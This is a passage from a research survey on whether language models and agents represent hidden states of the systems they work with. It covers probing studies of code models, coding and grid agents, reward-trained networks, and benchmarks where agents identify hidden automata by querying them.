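where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they found a different and meaningless one for each sample of solar systems. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true state as its input.

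The comparison is somewhat unfair. A light planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit, so a network given only positions has little information about that mass. But the data do include the planet's distance from its sun, and a network that had learned Newton's law should at least have found that the force weakens with the square of that distance. More likely, the network didn't need the law to predict positions. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions accurately from the shapes of their orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained those orbits.

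### State written out line by line

A network can also write the state down instead of carrying it in its activations. Code world models are language models trained on execution traces, which record all of a Python program's variables at each executed line. Such a model predicts what a program returns by writing out the trace. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) studied where these traces go wrong. The model he tested gave the correct output for 85% of the short programs in one standard benchmark and 91% in another.

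Some errors occurred because traces ran out of space. The others were concentrated in strings, which made up 46% of the outputs in the first benchmark but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani then tested nested simple functions. With numbers, lists and other non-string types, the model was right every time at a depth of five, though he tested only ten programs of each type. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75% at a depth of two to 25% at a depth of five. It got single string functions right about 95% of the time, so if the errors had been independent, its accuracy at a depth of five would have been around 79%.

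Rahmani blames the way language models divide text into chunks called tokens. For example, the separator "-." is a single token on its own but not within "a-.-.b", where the characters combine differently. A model asked to split the text at the separator may therefore fail to find it. Nesting functions would make this worse, since each function passes on a string that may divide in an unfamiliar way. The model may have learned the rules of string functions, but tokenization hides the characters they apply to.

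Rahmani also gave the model programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables. Its accuracy fell sharply when there were more than 64 shuffles. Typically it miscopied the next line of the program, then updated the variables correctly for the wrong line. It seldom applied a shuffle incorrectly. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps. It could therefore work out the next state fairly reliably from the current state and the action, but was less reliable at identifying the next action. The written record makes updating the variables much easier than tracking a hidden state, because the model only has to work out one step at a time.

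### From decodable to usable

Language models often answer questions about code without writing a trace, so they have to do the computation across their layers. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, followed this process in 16 models, using short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. At each layer, they used a linear probe to test whether the activations contained the answer. To test whether the model could use it, they copied that layer's activation vector into a second run, in which the model saw the question but not the program, and ran the remaining layers.

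In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model the researchers studied most closely, the answer became decodable on average 10.7 layers (about 38% of the network's depth) before it became usable. The gap also covered a substantial part of the network in the other models. Part of the gap could be due to chance, since a probe choosing among ten digits will sometimes guess right at an early layer. However, the main findings held up when the researchers required the measurements to be correct at two or three layers in a row.

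The model could fail by losing a usable answer or by never making a decodable answer usable. When the researchers increased the number of arithmetic steps from two to four, the share of programs on which the model lost a usable answer rose from 25% to 48%. With nested function calls, the answer more often became decodable but never usable. Interventions supported this distinction. Where the model had lost a usable answer, putting the earlier activations back at a later layer restored the correct output in 48% of cases. Where the answer had never become usable, moving the first decodable version into the last few layers corrected between 22% and 38% of cases, depending on the task.

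Chen and colleagues also compared programs that use a loop with programs that list the same steps one after another. The answer became decodable at about the same depth in both, but the model more often failed to make it usable when the steps were written out. A system that tracked only what the program does would treat both versions alike.

### Why a correct state can sit on a broken map

Probes and coherence tests hold a network to very different standards. A probe's score is an average over squares in typical games. At 99.6% accuracy per square, about 23% of Othello boards would still contain at least one error if the errors were independent. A network may fail a coherence test because of a single error among all possible sequences, including ones that almost never occur. The chess networks could score very well on probes and still fail a coherence test in nearly every game.

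A network that works out each state afresh from the list of moves also doesn't need a general rule for how actions change the state. It can use one set of cues for one corner of the board and another late in the game. Training corrects each cue where examples are common, but does little to make the cues agree where examples are rare. It also does nothing to preserve distinctions that don't affect the next move. Even when the network represents the state correctly, later layers may fail to use it, as happened with the chess networks and the short Python programs.

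The networks trained on one system learned through changes to their weights, usually over millions of examples. An agent that meets a new system has fixed weights and perhaps a few dozen queries, and a rule about the Othello squares A4, B4 and C4 won't help it with an unfamiliar lock. The Othello results therefore show that learning to predict can lead a network to represent a hidden state, but they don't show that a language model can do this for a system it has just met. The failures don't rule this out, because a language model has more to draw on than a network trained only on taxi routes. It has read about switches, counters and timers, and may be able to recombine these ideas.

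The studies of code come closer to an agent's situation, because the programs can be new to the model. But the model already knows the rules of Python and can see the whole program, whereas an agent probing a hidden system must discover the rules as well as apply them. If Rahmani's result carries over, an agent that writes down the state after every action should keep track of it for longer than one that relies on its activations. Its record could still be wrong, since each entry depends on what the agent believes the last action did.

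## Reading the internal states of agents during a task

Unlike Othello-GPT, an agent in the middle of a task changes its situation through its own actions, and much of its information is spread through a long record of earlier steps. Few researchers have examined a language model's activations under these conditions. This work requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from small and medium-sized open models, not the strongest commercial ones.

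### Coding agents

The largest of these studies, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 software tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. Each model could read files, edit code and run tests for up to 100 steps. Up to ten attempts at each task produced 22,714 trajectories (complete runs), with a median of 52 steps and two edits.

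The researchers tested every version of the program for four properties: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes all the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and whether it breaks a test that used to pass. They recorded the residual stream at five of the model's 40 layers, on every fifth token it generated, and trained a linear probe for each property. No task appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a task it had already seen.

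They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen position where the property holds than to one where it doesn't. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. The table gives the best layer for each probe.

| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
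| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a working test | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

AUC fell to about 0.50 when the researchers retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels. Probes for passing tests also worked on the benchmark they had not been trained on, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.78.

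They then trained probes to predict the program's properties a given number of steps later. For Laguna on SWE-Bench-Verified, the AUC for predicting whether the program passes all tests fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 for the program 25 steps later. On SWE-Bench-Pro, it fell from 0.82 to 0.65. Beyond 25 steps, it levelled off at about 0.52 on SWE-Bench-Verified and 0.60 on SWE-Bench-Pro. Silva and colleagues conclude that coding agents anticipate the results of their edits up to roughly 25 steps ahead.

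### What the probes may be reading

Shuffling the labels shows that the probes cannot fit arbitrary labels, but it doesn't identify which cue they use, because it breaks the link between the labels and every cue at once.

One simple cue for a probe is how far the agent has got in the task. Each task starts with a program that fails some of its tests, so every position before the first edit has the label "fails". Suppose half of the recorded positions come before the first edit, and the program passes at half of the later ones. A probe that could tell only whether the agent had edited anything yet would have an AUC of 0.83. The real proportions differ, but the example shows that a probe can score well without any knowledge of the program. Test output is another cue, because agents run tests and the results stay in the record. Reading those results is a sensible way to learn about a program,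 but it doesn't require a model of how the program works.

The probes for whether code parses also call for caution, because they may be detecting which programming language the agent is writing in. On SWE-Bench-Pro, which mixes several languages, the probe scored 0.76 at Laguna's first layer, nearly as high as at its best layer. On the other benchmark, where nearly all the programs are in Python and parse correctly, the probe was close to useless.

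Some of the apparent foresight may also be knowledge of the current program. The median trajectory has only two edits, so the program is sometimes unchanged 25 steps later.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested another simple cue, problem difficulty. They did not study agents. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten solutions to every programming problem, and linear probes predicted which solutions would pass the tests. The researchers calculated AUC over all solutions, and also over pairs of solutions to the same problem, which removes the effect of difficulty.

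| Where the probe reads the activations | Qwen3-Coder, all | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| End of the finished code | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the probe did almost as well before the model had written any code as afterwards. The earlier probe can only have been using information about the problem. In gpt-oss-20b, the activations did carry information about the particular solution, but when the researchers applied the probe to a programming language it had not been trained on, its AUC for solutions to the same problem fell from 0.78 to 0.62.

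Changing the language also removed most of the probes' advantage over a much simpler signal, the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the code is correct. For gpt-oss-20b, the score of a probe on the activations during that question fell from 0.86 to 0.69, while the score of the "Yes" probability stayed at about 0.69 to 0.70. Qwen3-Coder's probe still scored slightly higher than its "Yes" probability, but the difference was not statistically significant.

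Silva and colleagues still seem to have measured more than difficulty. If their probes read nothing else, they should have predicted the program 50 steps ahead about as well as the current one, but for Laguna they did much worse. The activations evidently contained information about the current moment, but this could be the agent's progress, its confidence or the recorded test results. Since the researchers have several attempts at most tasks, they could compare attempts at the same task after the same number of steps. They have not done this, and they leave causal interventions to future work, so it is unclear whether the agents use the information.

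### Maps of a visible grid

A grid is much simpler than a software project, and researchers can compare a decoded map of it with the real grid, square by square. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text drawing of a grid 7 to 15 squares wide, showing the walls, the goal and the agent's position. At each step, the model reasoned in text and then chose one of four moves.

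The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. Their probe took these activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. They repeated this for every square to draw what they call a cognitive map. A linear probe got only 39% of squares right. A small neural network got about 70%, although a probe of that kind may compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

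The map usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but it also marked several squares around them and showed walls poorly. The most likely position was still within two squares of the true one on average, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 42% to 66%, where random guessing would give 25%.

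Arghal and colleagues checked whether the agent's actions fitted this map by working out the best moves on it. The agent made one of these moves 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 58% would have been correct on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent sometimes acted sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. The agent's moves were optimal in the real grid about 87% of the time, so the real grid explains its behaviour slightly better than the decoded map does. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right in the real grid (61% of the time in the largest grids and 87% in the smallest), so the agent must have used information that the probe missed. There are also only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so some mistakes would look correct by chance even on an inaccurate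 map.

In one of Arghal and colleagues' behavioural tests, what the agent did looks more like pattern-matching. They put a useless key in a grid with no door. The agent still picked it up in 17% of trajectories, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games that keys lead to progress, and did not fully suppress this association. On grids where the key did open a door, the agent always succeeded. An agent with a usable map can therefore still move towards a familiar object that doesn't help it.

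### From the map to the move

If the agent chooses its moves from the decoded map, changing the map should change the moves. Arghal and colleagues built pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activations from one grid into a run on the other. This always changed the chosen move when they copied activations at all layers at once, but never in 456 runs when they copied them at a single layer, even for the whole drawing.

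The second result is not strong evidence for a map either, because replacing the drawing's activations at every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different drawing. The first result doesn't prove that the model lacks a map, because later layers may have restored the original information, as they tended to do in Othello-GPT.

Several of the same researchers looked more closely at the step from state to action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used the same model on a fixed grid with a key and a locked door. A probe gave the probability that the agent was in each possible state, and a second model estimated from the agent's choices how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is

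*R* = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken),

with both expectations calculated from the decoded probabilities. Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.8 that the goal is one square to the right and 0.2 that it is one square to the left, and only the goal has any value, which is 1. Moving right is then worth 0.8 and moving left 0.2. An agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

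Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The probe's accuracy in finding the agent's exact square fell from 35% before reasoning to 13% after. Reasoning therefore brought the model's actions closer to its decoded state, while that state became harder to read. However, the estimated values predicted the agent's moves in new states only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, so the 0.47 gap in particular rests on a poor estimate of the agent's preferences.

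Some individual failures are easier to interpret. In three cases, the agent had the relevant information but did not act on it. It walked into a wall, although the model correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

Okcu and colleagues also found that when they inserted part of the reasoning from another decision, the model's choice followed the inserted text. Targeted edits to activations had much less effect on the choice, even though a probe could easily read the state from those activations.

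Other researchers have found a similar mismatch outside grids. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a language model trained with rewards to play a board game. Its activations perfectly encoded whose turn it was, but pushing them along the direction for "the other player's turn" never made the model produce the other player's move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) had more success in repeated games. Changing a model's internal belief about its opponent's strategy moved its play closer to the expected response in about 70% of trials. An edit with no systematic effect might do the same in half of them, and the paper calls the influence weak.

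Even when editing a model's activations reliably controls its decision, the edit may reveal little about what the model knows. Campos and colleagues found a small part of the activations that determined whether a model judged a program correct. At some layers of gpt-oss-20b, swapping this part between two runs produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But when the programming language changed, the same part was no better than a randomly chosen one at predicting whether the verdict was right.

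### Keeping what the goal needs

Agents may lose spatial detail during reasoning because their task does not require it. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) argued that researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about world models because they probed for the complete state, which many tasks do not require. Suppose a text describes which objects are in which boxes. Someone who only has to report how many objects each box holds can forget which objects they are, but then could not say which box holds the key, or what the boxes will contain after someone moves it.

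They distinguished three levels of detail. The finest keeps everything needed to predict future states. A coarser one keeps only how much each action helps or harms progress towards the goal. The coarsest keeps only the best next action. In their test, a model had to rearrange objects among a row of containers. At the finest level it would have to track the location of every object, while at the coarsest it needed only the next object to handle and its direction.

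Llama2-13b and Mistral completed about 3% and 2% of these tasks without extra training, and 88% and 92% after training on examples. Probes showed that models that did the task reasonably well tended to keep the distinctions that mattered for the goal and drop the rest of the world's state.

This also affects how to interpret Othello-GPT. The set of legal moves nearly determines the board, so a network that keeps only what it needs to name legal moves will appear to have a complete model. Dropping detail is riskier for an agent exploring an unfamiliar system, because it may not yet know which distinctions its next goal will require. If it has learned only which button to press next, it cannot work out what to do when the goal changes.

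Agents can also make this selection in writing, where it is easier to test. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that use learned programs to turn observations into a short list of variables. In a household search task, the list includes the agent's location, the places it has searched and what it is carrying. Hiding a group of these variables from the agent significantly reduced its success rate for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36 percentage points. This is direct evidence that the agent uses the written state, and it is clearer than the evidence from any of the activation studies of coding or grid agents.

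### When reward teaches a network to track state

Developers often train agents by rewarding success, so it matters whether reward alone teaches a network to represent a hidden state. Allchin (2026) studied this in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, using hidden automata and recurrent networks of about 63,000 parameters, far smaller than any current language model.

In the simplest task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, much like the count in the three-button lock. At each step, the network chooses the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment chooses at random. The network sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward only if the final count is even. Because Allchin knows the automaton, he can calculate the best achievable reward and train a probe to read the true state. He measures the probe's success as

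recovery = (*a* − *m*) / (1 − *m*),

where *a* is the probe's accuracy and *m* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. If *m* is 50% and the probe is right 70% of the time, recovery is 0.4. He counts anything below 0.5 as a failure to recover the state.

Most of the hardest automata were permutation automata, in which no symbol ever takes two different states to the same state. In the lock, buttons 1 and 2 meet this condition, but button 3 leads to "open" from both "odd" and "open". On 153 new automata, the state probe failed for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and for 20 of the other 50. Networks of the same design could represent these states when he trained them on the correct answers, so the failures came from learning by reward.

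His likely explanation is that the network can't learn from the final reward which early choices were good. In the odd-or-even task, a single random symbol later on makes both outcomes equally likely, so the reward carries no information about an earlier choice unless the network already reacts to later symbols. In another task, a counter with five states, he added a signal that revealed the state only 10% of the time. Average reward rose from 50% to 90% of the best achievable, and to 93% when he also trained the network to predict the signal.

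The probe recovered the state in 26 of the 28 automata on which the networks earned at least 85% of the best achievable reward, so high reward was a good sign that the state was represented. Low reward was weaker evidence that the state was missing, because the probe also recovered it on another 21 automata where the network performed poorly. Editing the activations gave mixed results. In networks with extra training to predict the true state, changing the decoded state produced the predicted action 32% to 68% of the time, compared with at most 21% for random edits. On a task learned from reward alone, two of five networks responded no more to these edits than to random ones.

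Allchin also ran a preliminary version on Qwen2.5 language models, which had to choose symbols without writing reasoning. In an untrained 3-billion-parameter model, a probe for the five-state counter was 61% accurate after eight symbols, compared with 20% by chance. This probably isn't evidence that the model was tracking the counter, because nobody had told it the rule. There are only 256 possible sequences of eight binary symbols, so the probe may have learned which state goes with each sequence.

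The probe's accuracy was near chance by 24 symbols. Even training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to report the state achieved at most a quarter of the possible improvement over chance on counters with three or more states, and larger models did no better. An agent that cannot write anything down may therefore lose count quickly. Rahmani's code models kept track for much longer because they wrote out each state.

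### A system met for the first time

The best evidence that a language model can represent a hidden system it has just encountered comes from models that read but do not act. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of letters such as "F Q V F Q". Each string came from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a letter with each move. The language models' weights did not change, and the researchers had newly designed 30 of the 40 machines.

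The best possible predictor keeps a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. If *b* is the current list of probabilities, and the matrix *T*ₓ gives the chance of each move that emits letter *x*, then after seeing *x* the new belief is

*b*′ = *b T*ₓ / (the sum of the entries of *b T*ₓ).

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Linear probes could read these beliefs from the activations with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit), while probes trained on shuffled beliefs failed. The models predicted the next letter about as well as before when Balcells and colleagues replaced the relevant part of the activations with the value for the correct belief, but much worse when they used the value for an unrelated belief. So the models used their representation of the unfamiliar machine's state to make predictions.

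However, the researchers had chosen machines that the models predicted well, and learning was slow. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, and the main probes used only activations from after 15,000 letters. An agent with a few dozen queries gets far less data, although it can choose informative queries. The models also didn't fully use the information they represented. Qwen3.5-9B's final predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters, even though the model's activations contained enough information to do better.

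Arghal and colleagues tried a grid that the agent had to explore, with most squares hidden until it came near them. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. The researchers studied the models' activations only in fully visible grids. Much stronger models have appeared since and may explore better.

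None of the studies reported here intervenes on a frontier agent's representation of a system that the agent has just explored. For the three-button lock, such an experiment would switch the count in the activations from odd to even, as described earlier, after the agent had discovered the rule through its own presses. The record of its presses, and possibly its notes, would still show the true count, so the experimenter would have to stop the model from working it out again.

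## Tests in which agents must identify a hidden system by querying it

Researchers can test what an agent infers about a system without access to the agent's activations. They build a machine, let the agent query it without seeing its structure, and compare what the agent infers with its actual structure. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) did this with automata, small machines with a fixed number of states that accept some strings of letters and reject others.

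The agents could make two kinds of query. In a membership query, the agent names a string and learns whether the machine accepts it. With the three-button lock, the agent would reset the lock, press a sequence of buttons and see whether the bolt is open. In an equivalence query, the agent submits a complete machine, with all its states and transitions, as a guess. The experimenters' program either confirms that the guess accepts exactly the right strings or returns a counterexample, a string that the guessed machine wrongly accepts or rejects. The agent succeeds only if the program confirms one of its guesses.

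### How L* finds the states

Computer scientists have had a reliable method for this task since 1987, when Dana Angluin published the L* algorithm. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) describes how L* keeps a table of results. Each row stands for a string that leads to some state, each column for an ending to add to it, and each cell records whether the machine accepts the combination. L* treats two strings with identical rows as leading to the same state until their rows differ in a new column. This applies the rule about equivalent histories from the start of the report to the histories tried so far.

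Menaged and colleagues recorded L* and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as each tried to identify the same hidden machine, which accepts any string of *a*s and *b*s that contains at least one *b*.

| Step | L* | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b*? Accepted | Guess: accepts nothing. Wrong, it accepts *bba* |
| 2 | *a*? Rejected | Guess: accepts everything. Wrong, it rejects *aaa* |
| 3 | Empty string? Rejected | Guess: accepts any string containing *b*. Correct |
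| 4 | *bb*? Accepted | |
| 5 | *ba*? Accepted | |
| 6 | Guess: accepts any string containing *b*. Correct | |

The first three queries show that the machine has at least two states, because it rejects the empty string and accepts *b*. The letter *a* also seems to keep the machine in the first state. L* then queries *bb* and *ba* to determine where each letter leads from the second state. The machine accepts both strings, so both letters seem to keep it in that state. The table now gives a next state for every state and letter, so L* can submit a guess.

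Gemini took half as many steps, but its last guess, "contains *b*", went well beyond its evidence. The only evidence was that the machine accepts *bba* and rejects *aaa*, which also fits "starts with *b*" and "has *b* as its second letter". Gemini may have chosen its rule because it is simple and familiar. Choosing such rules works well on tiny machines, since only 24 different two-state machines are possible with two letters. With four states there are about 56,000, and few of them have a short description.

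L* needs more steps when two states look alike. On the lock, no single press opens the bolt, so its first hypothesis would be that the bolt never opens. The counterexample 1, 3 refutes this, and L* adds rows for 1 and for 1, 3. Pressing nothing and pressing 1 both leave the bolt shut, but pressing 3 next has different results in the two cases. L* therefore adds "then press 3" as a column, which separates even counts from odd ones, and its second hypothesis is correct. The whole search takes 17 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

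Mascherbauer and Aichernig wrote L* in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. They proved that L* always finishes and that, if the answers to its equivalence queries are truthful, it finds the smallest correct machine. L* therefore can't fail Menaged and colleagues' test, and its perfect score is evidence only that the task is solvable.

### Eighty hidden machines

Menaged and colleagues drew 80 machines at random, 20 in each of four sizes, from two or three states up to eight or nine. For each machine, they ran L* and a newer algorithm called TTT, and allowed the agent twice as many queries as whichever algorithm needed fewer. They tested six language models. Some runs took about 20 hours and cost about $50.

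Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% of the machines with four or five states. No model identified more than 25% (five of 20) of the machines with eight or nine states. When Gemini succeeded on these largest machines, it used about 46% more queries than TTT. The three models that ran without a reasoning stage (GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) identified no machine with four or more states.

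The 85% success rate is strong evidence that a language model agent can build a correct model of a system it has never seen. A confirmed guess gives the right result for every string, including those the agent never tried, and there are far too many four-state machines for the agent to have guessed 17 out of 20 by luck. However, this is evidence only of a model the agent wrote down, not of one in the network's activations.

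The agents don't seem to have copied L* or TTT from their training data, because none ever made the same sequence of queries as either algorithm. Gemini also relied much more on equivalence queries, which submit a complete guess and return a counterexample if it is wrong. L* never needs more of these queries than the machine has states, but Gemini exceeded that number in 92.5% of the tasks. Relying on them would work poorly in real software, where nobody is available to answer them. Gemini's guesses also sometimes stayed the same size or shrank, whereas each new guess by L* has more states than the one before.

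### Evidence that agents lack and evidence they don't use

An agent can fail because its queries revealed too little, or because it didn't work out what they revealed. To tell these apart, Menaged and colleagues took the strings that each unsuccessful agent had collected and gave them to three passive learners, older algorithms that infer a machine from a fixed list of accepted and rejected strings. They concluded that the agent had enough evidence but failed to use it if at least one learner found the hidden machine, and that it had gathered too little if none did.

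Every model failed in both ways. Not gathering enough evidence accounted for most of the weaker models' failures and a smaller share of the stronger models' failures. This division is only approximate. Passive learners of this kind merge states wherever the data allow it, so they can reach the right machine by luck from evidence that also fits other machines. They can also miss a machine that a more thorough search would find. And an agent that misreads its evidence will probably choose its next query badly, so an early reasoning mistake can be counted as a failure to gather evidence.

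Uninformative queries are a more direct sign of trouble. Menaged and colleagues counted a membership query as uninformative if it repeated an earlier string, and an equivalence query if it repeated an earlier guess or contradicted an earlier answer. These queries became more common as runs went on. After about 60 steps, they made up about 20% of the queries even for the most consistent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The L* and TTT algorithms make no such queries. Part of the rise is probably because agents solve the easy machines early, so the later steps come mostly from machines they are struggling with.

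The harness included every earlier query and answer in the prompt, which always fit within the model's context window, so the agents still had the evidence when they made these queries. An agent that submitted a guess contradicted by that evidence had failed to check the guess against it.

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with regular expressions, short formulas that describe sets of strings. The models sometimes proposed an expression that misclassified examples listed in the prompt. The researchers added a loop that tests each proposal against all the known examples and returns the errors to the model so it can try again. They also supplied counterexamples and had the model review its earlier reasoning. On the hardest tasks, these changes together raised success from 3.2% to 38.1% in one collection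 and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. The baseline was ordinary prompting without counterexamples, so the consistency check can account for only part of the gain.

### Newer models with code

Menaged and colleagues' agents had handicaps that agents in practical use often don't have. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every step, so the agent had to rebuild its ideas about the machine from the record alone each time. Experiments with unfamiliar games suggest that keeping this reasoning can matter a great deal. The agents also couldn't run code, which would have let them check a guess against the record in a fraction of a second. An agent with code could even write L* and let the program choose the queries, though that would show more about its programming skill than about its ability to work out hidden structure.

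The query budget also limited how many tasks some models solved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have solved no tasks with only as many queries as the better classical algorithm needed. With twice as many, it solved 55%, so it might have solved more with a larger budget. Gemini gained much less from the extra queries.

The models are no longer the best available, and the researchers tried a GPT model with reasoning on only one machine of each size because of the cost. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a rerun with newer models and code. One of its 20 games, Model Auditor, hides a new machine in each episode. The machine's parts add inputs together, compare them with a threshold, delay a signal by one step, or count up and down within limits, and its two outputs depend on a shared hidden state. The player can make 40 queries and then must predict the outputs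 over ten unseen steps. There are no equivalence queries, so the player must judge when its model of the machine is good enough.

The table gives average scores out of 100 over five episodes for the models that played both without tools and in OpenCode, a harness that provides files and a command line.

| Model | No tools, no memory of earlier episodes | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6 | 88.0 |
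| Kimi K3 | 54.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.4 | 7.6 |

Opus 5 reached 92.9 in Claude Code, the harness made by its developer, Anthropic. Its score of 15.6 without tools looks odd because it was the same in all three trials and under two other ways of storing experience. Opus 5 may have been repeating a default behaviour without investigating the machine, in which case Kimi K3's improvement is a better guide to what the tools add. OpenCode also carries information between episodes, so code isn't the only difference between the columns.

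Li and colleagues found that successful agents wrote programs to infer the rules and check their predictions. In the most complete version of this method, the agent finds the machines that fit all the observations, then checks whether they predict the same final ten steps. If they don't, the agent needs more evidence. Judging by GPT-5 Mini's score, having tools doesn't make a model use this method. Stronger models weren't always reliable either. GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in two of its three trials with OpenCode, but never got above 25 in the third.

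People did badly at Model Auditor. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game in the benchmark, and the student with the highest single Model Auditor score (70) averaged only 19.2 over the five episodes. Some players tested less or stopped testing in later episodes, so these scores partly measure patience, but they still suggest that identifying a hidden machine is hard for people without tools. Menaged and colleagues compared their agents only with algorithms designed for the task, a much higher standard than human performance.

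### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

Another standard is how much an ideal reasoner could have learned from the same evidence. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, applied it to three kinds of black box: short programs that turn a list of numbers into a single number, formal languages such as "some *A*s followed by the same number of *B*s", and an equation from economics that determines which of two baskets of goods a person would prefer. The ideal reasoner was a Bayesian program, which starts with a probability for each candidate rule and, after each observation, raises the probability of the rules that fit best.

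GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was first given between 2 and 100 randomly chosen observations. With only a few, it did better than the Bayesian program on the program and language tasks, perhaps because it already knew what kinds of rules are common. But it stopped improving after about 10 observations, while the Bayesian program kept getting better. Poor choice of queries can't explain this, because GPT-4o didn't choose the observations; it failed to use the evidence it was given. The comparison favours the Bayesian program, however, which worked with a set of possible rules suited to each task.

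Geng and colleagues had people examine 20 of the worst answers for each kind of black box. For the short programs, 17 of the 20 failures were needlessly complicated hypotheses based on overinterpreting the data. For the equation, 16 came from overlooking information or drawing vague conclusions from it. The failures for the languages were a mixture of both kinds.

GPT-4o improved on all three kinds of black box when it could choose up to 50 queries itself. The Bayesian program didn't consistently benefit from the same data, which suggests that GPT-4o's queries weren't consistently more informative than random observations. A separate run of GPT-4o that received the queries and answers as a list did worse than the run that had chosen the queries. Llama 3.3 70B likewise learned less from GPT-4o's queries than from its own. Geng and colleagues point to a similar result in people, who benefit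 less from other people's experiments than from their own.

They conclude that making queries helps the model because it can test and revise its own ideas. A simpler possibility is that the benefit comes as much from writing out an analysis as from choosing the queries. The run that received the finished list did not receive the written analysis used to choose the queries, and such analysis is useful in itself. When GPT-4o could analyse its data freely before querying, its score rose from 24.1 to 34.7 on the languages and from 43.4 to 50.8 on the short programs.

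### Exploring before the task is known

In ordinary use, an agent must learn how a system works without anyone grading its guesses, and it may then face a task it did not prepare for. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) designed WorldTest to imitate this in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. The agent explores a system for as long as it likes, with no score, and can reset it at any time. It then faces a task based on the same system, knowing the type of task in advance but not the details.

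AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks for each. In the first, the agent sees a partly hidden sequence of events and chooses which of six pictures completes the last frame. In the second, a rule changes while the agent is acting, and the agent must say when. With the lock, the agent would have to notice the first press at which rewired buttons behave differently. In the third, the agent must rearrange part of the grid to match a given arrangement. Each task depends on how the world works, but none requires the agent to describe its model in a particular form.

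Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. They report that people outperformed every model on all three types of task. However, about 20 people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th-percentile score as the human result, arguing that lower scores often reflect a lack of effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, the human result is therefore full marks if five of the 20 people succeed. Each model had only one attempt. The comparison shows that engaged people can solve these problems and that the models often couldn't, but it greatly overstates how well a typical participant did. Much stronger models have also appeared since.

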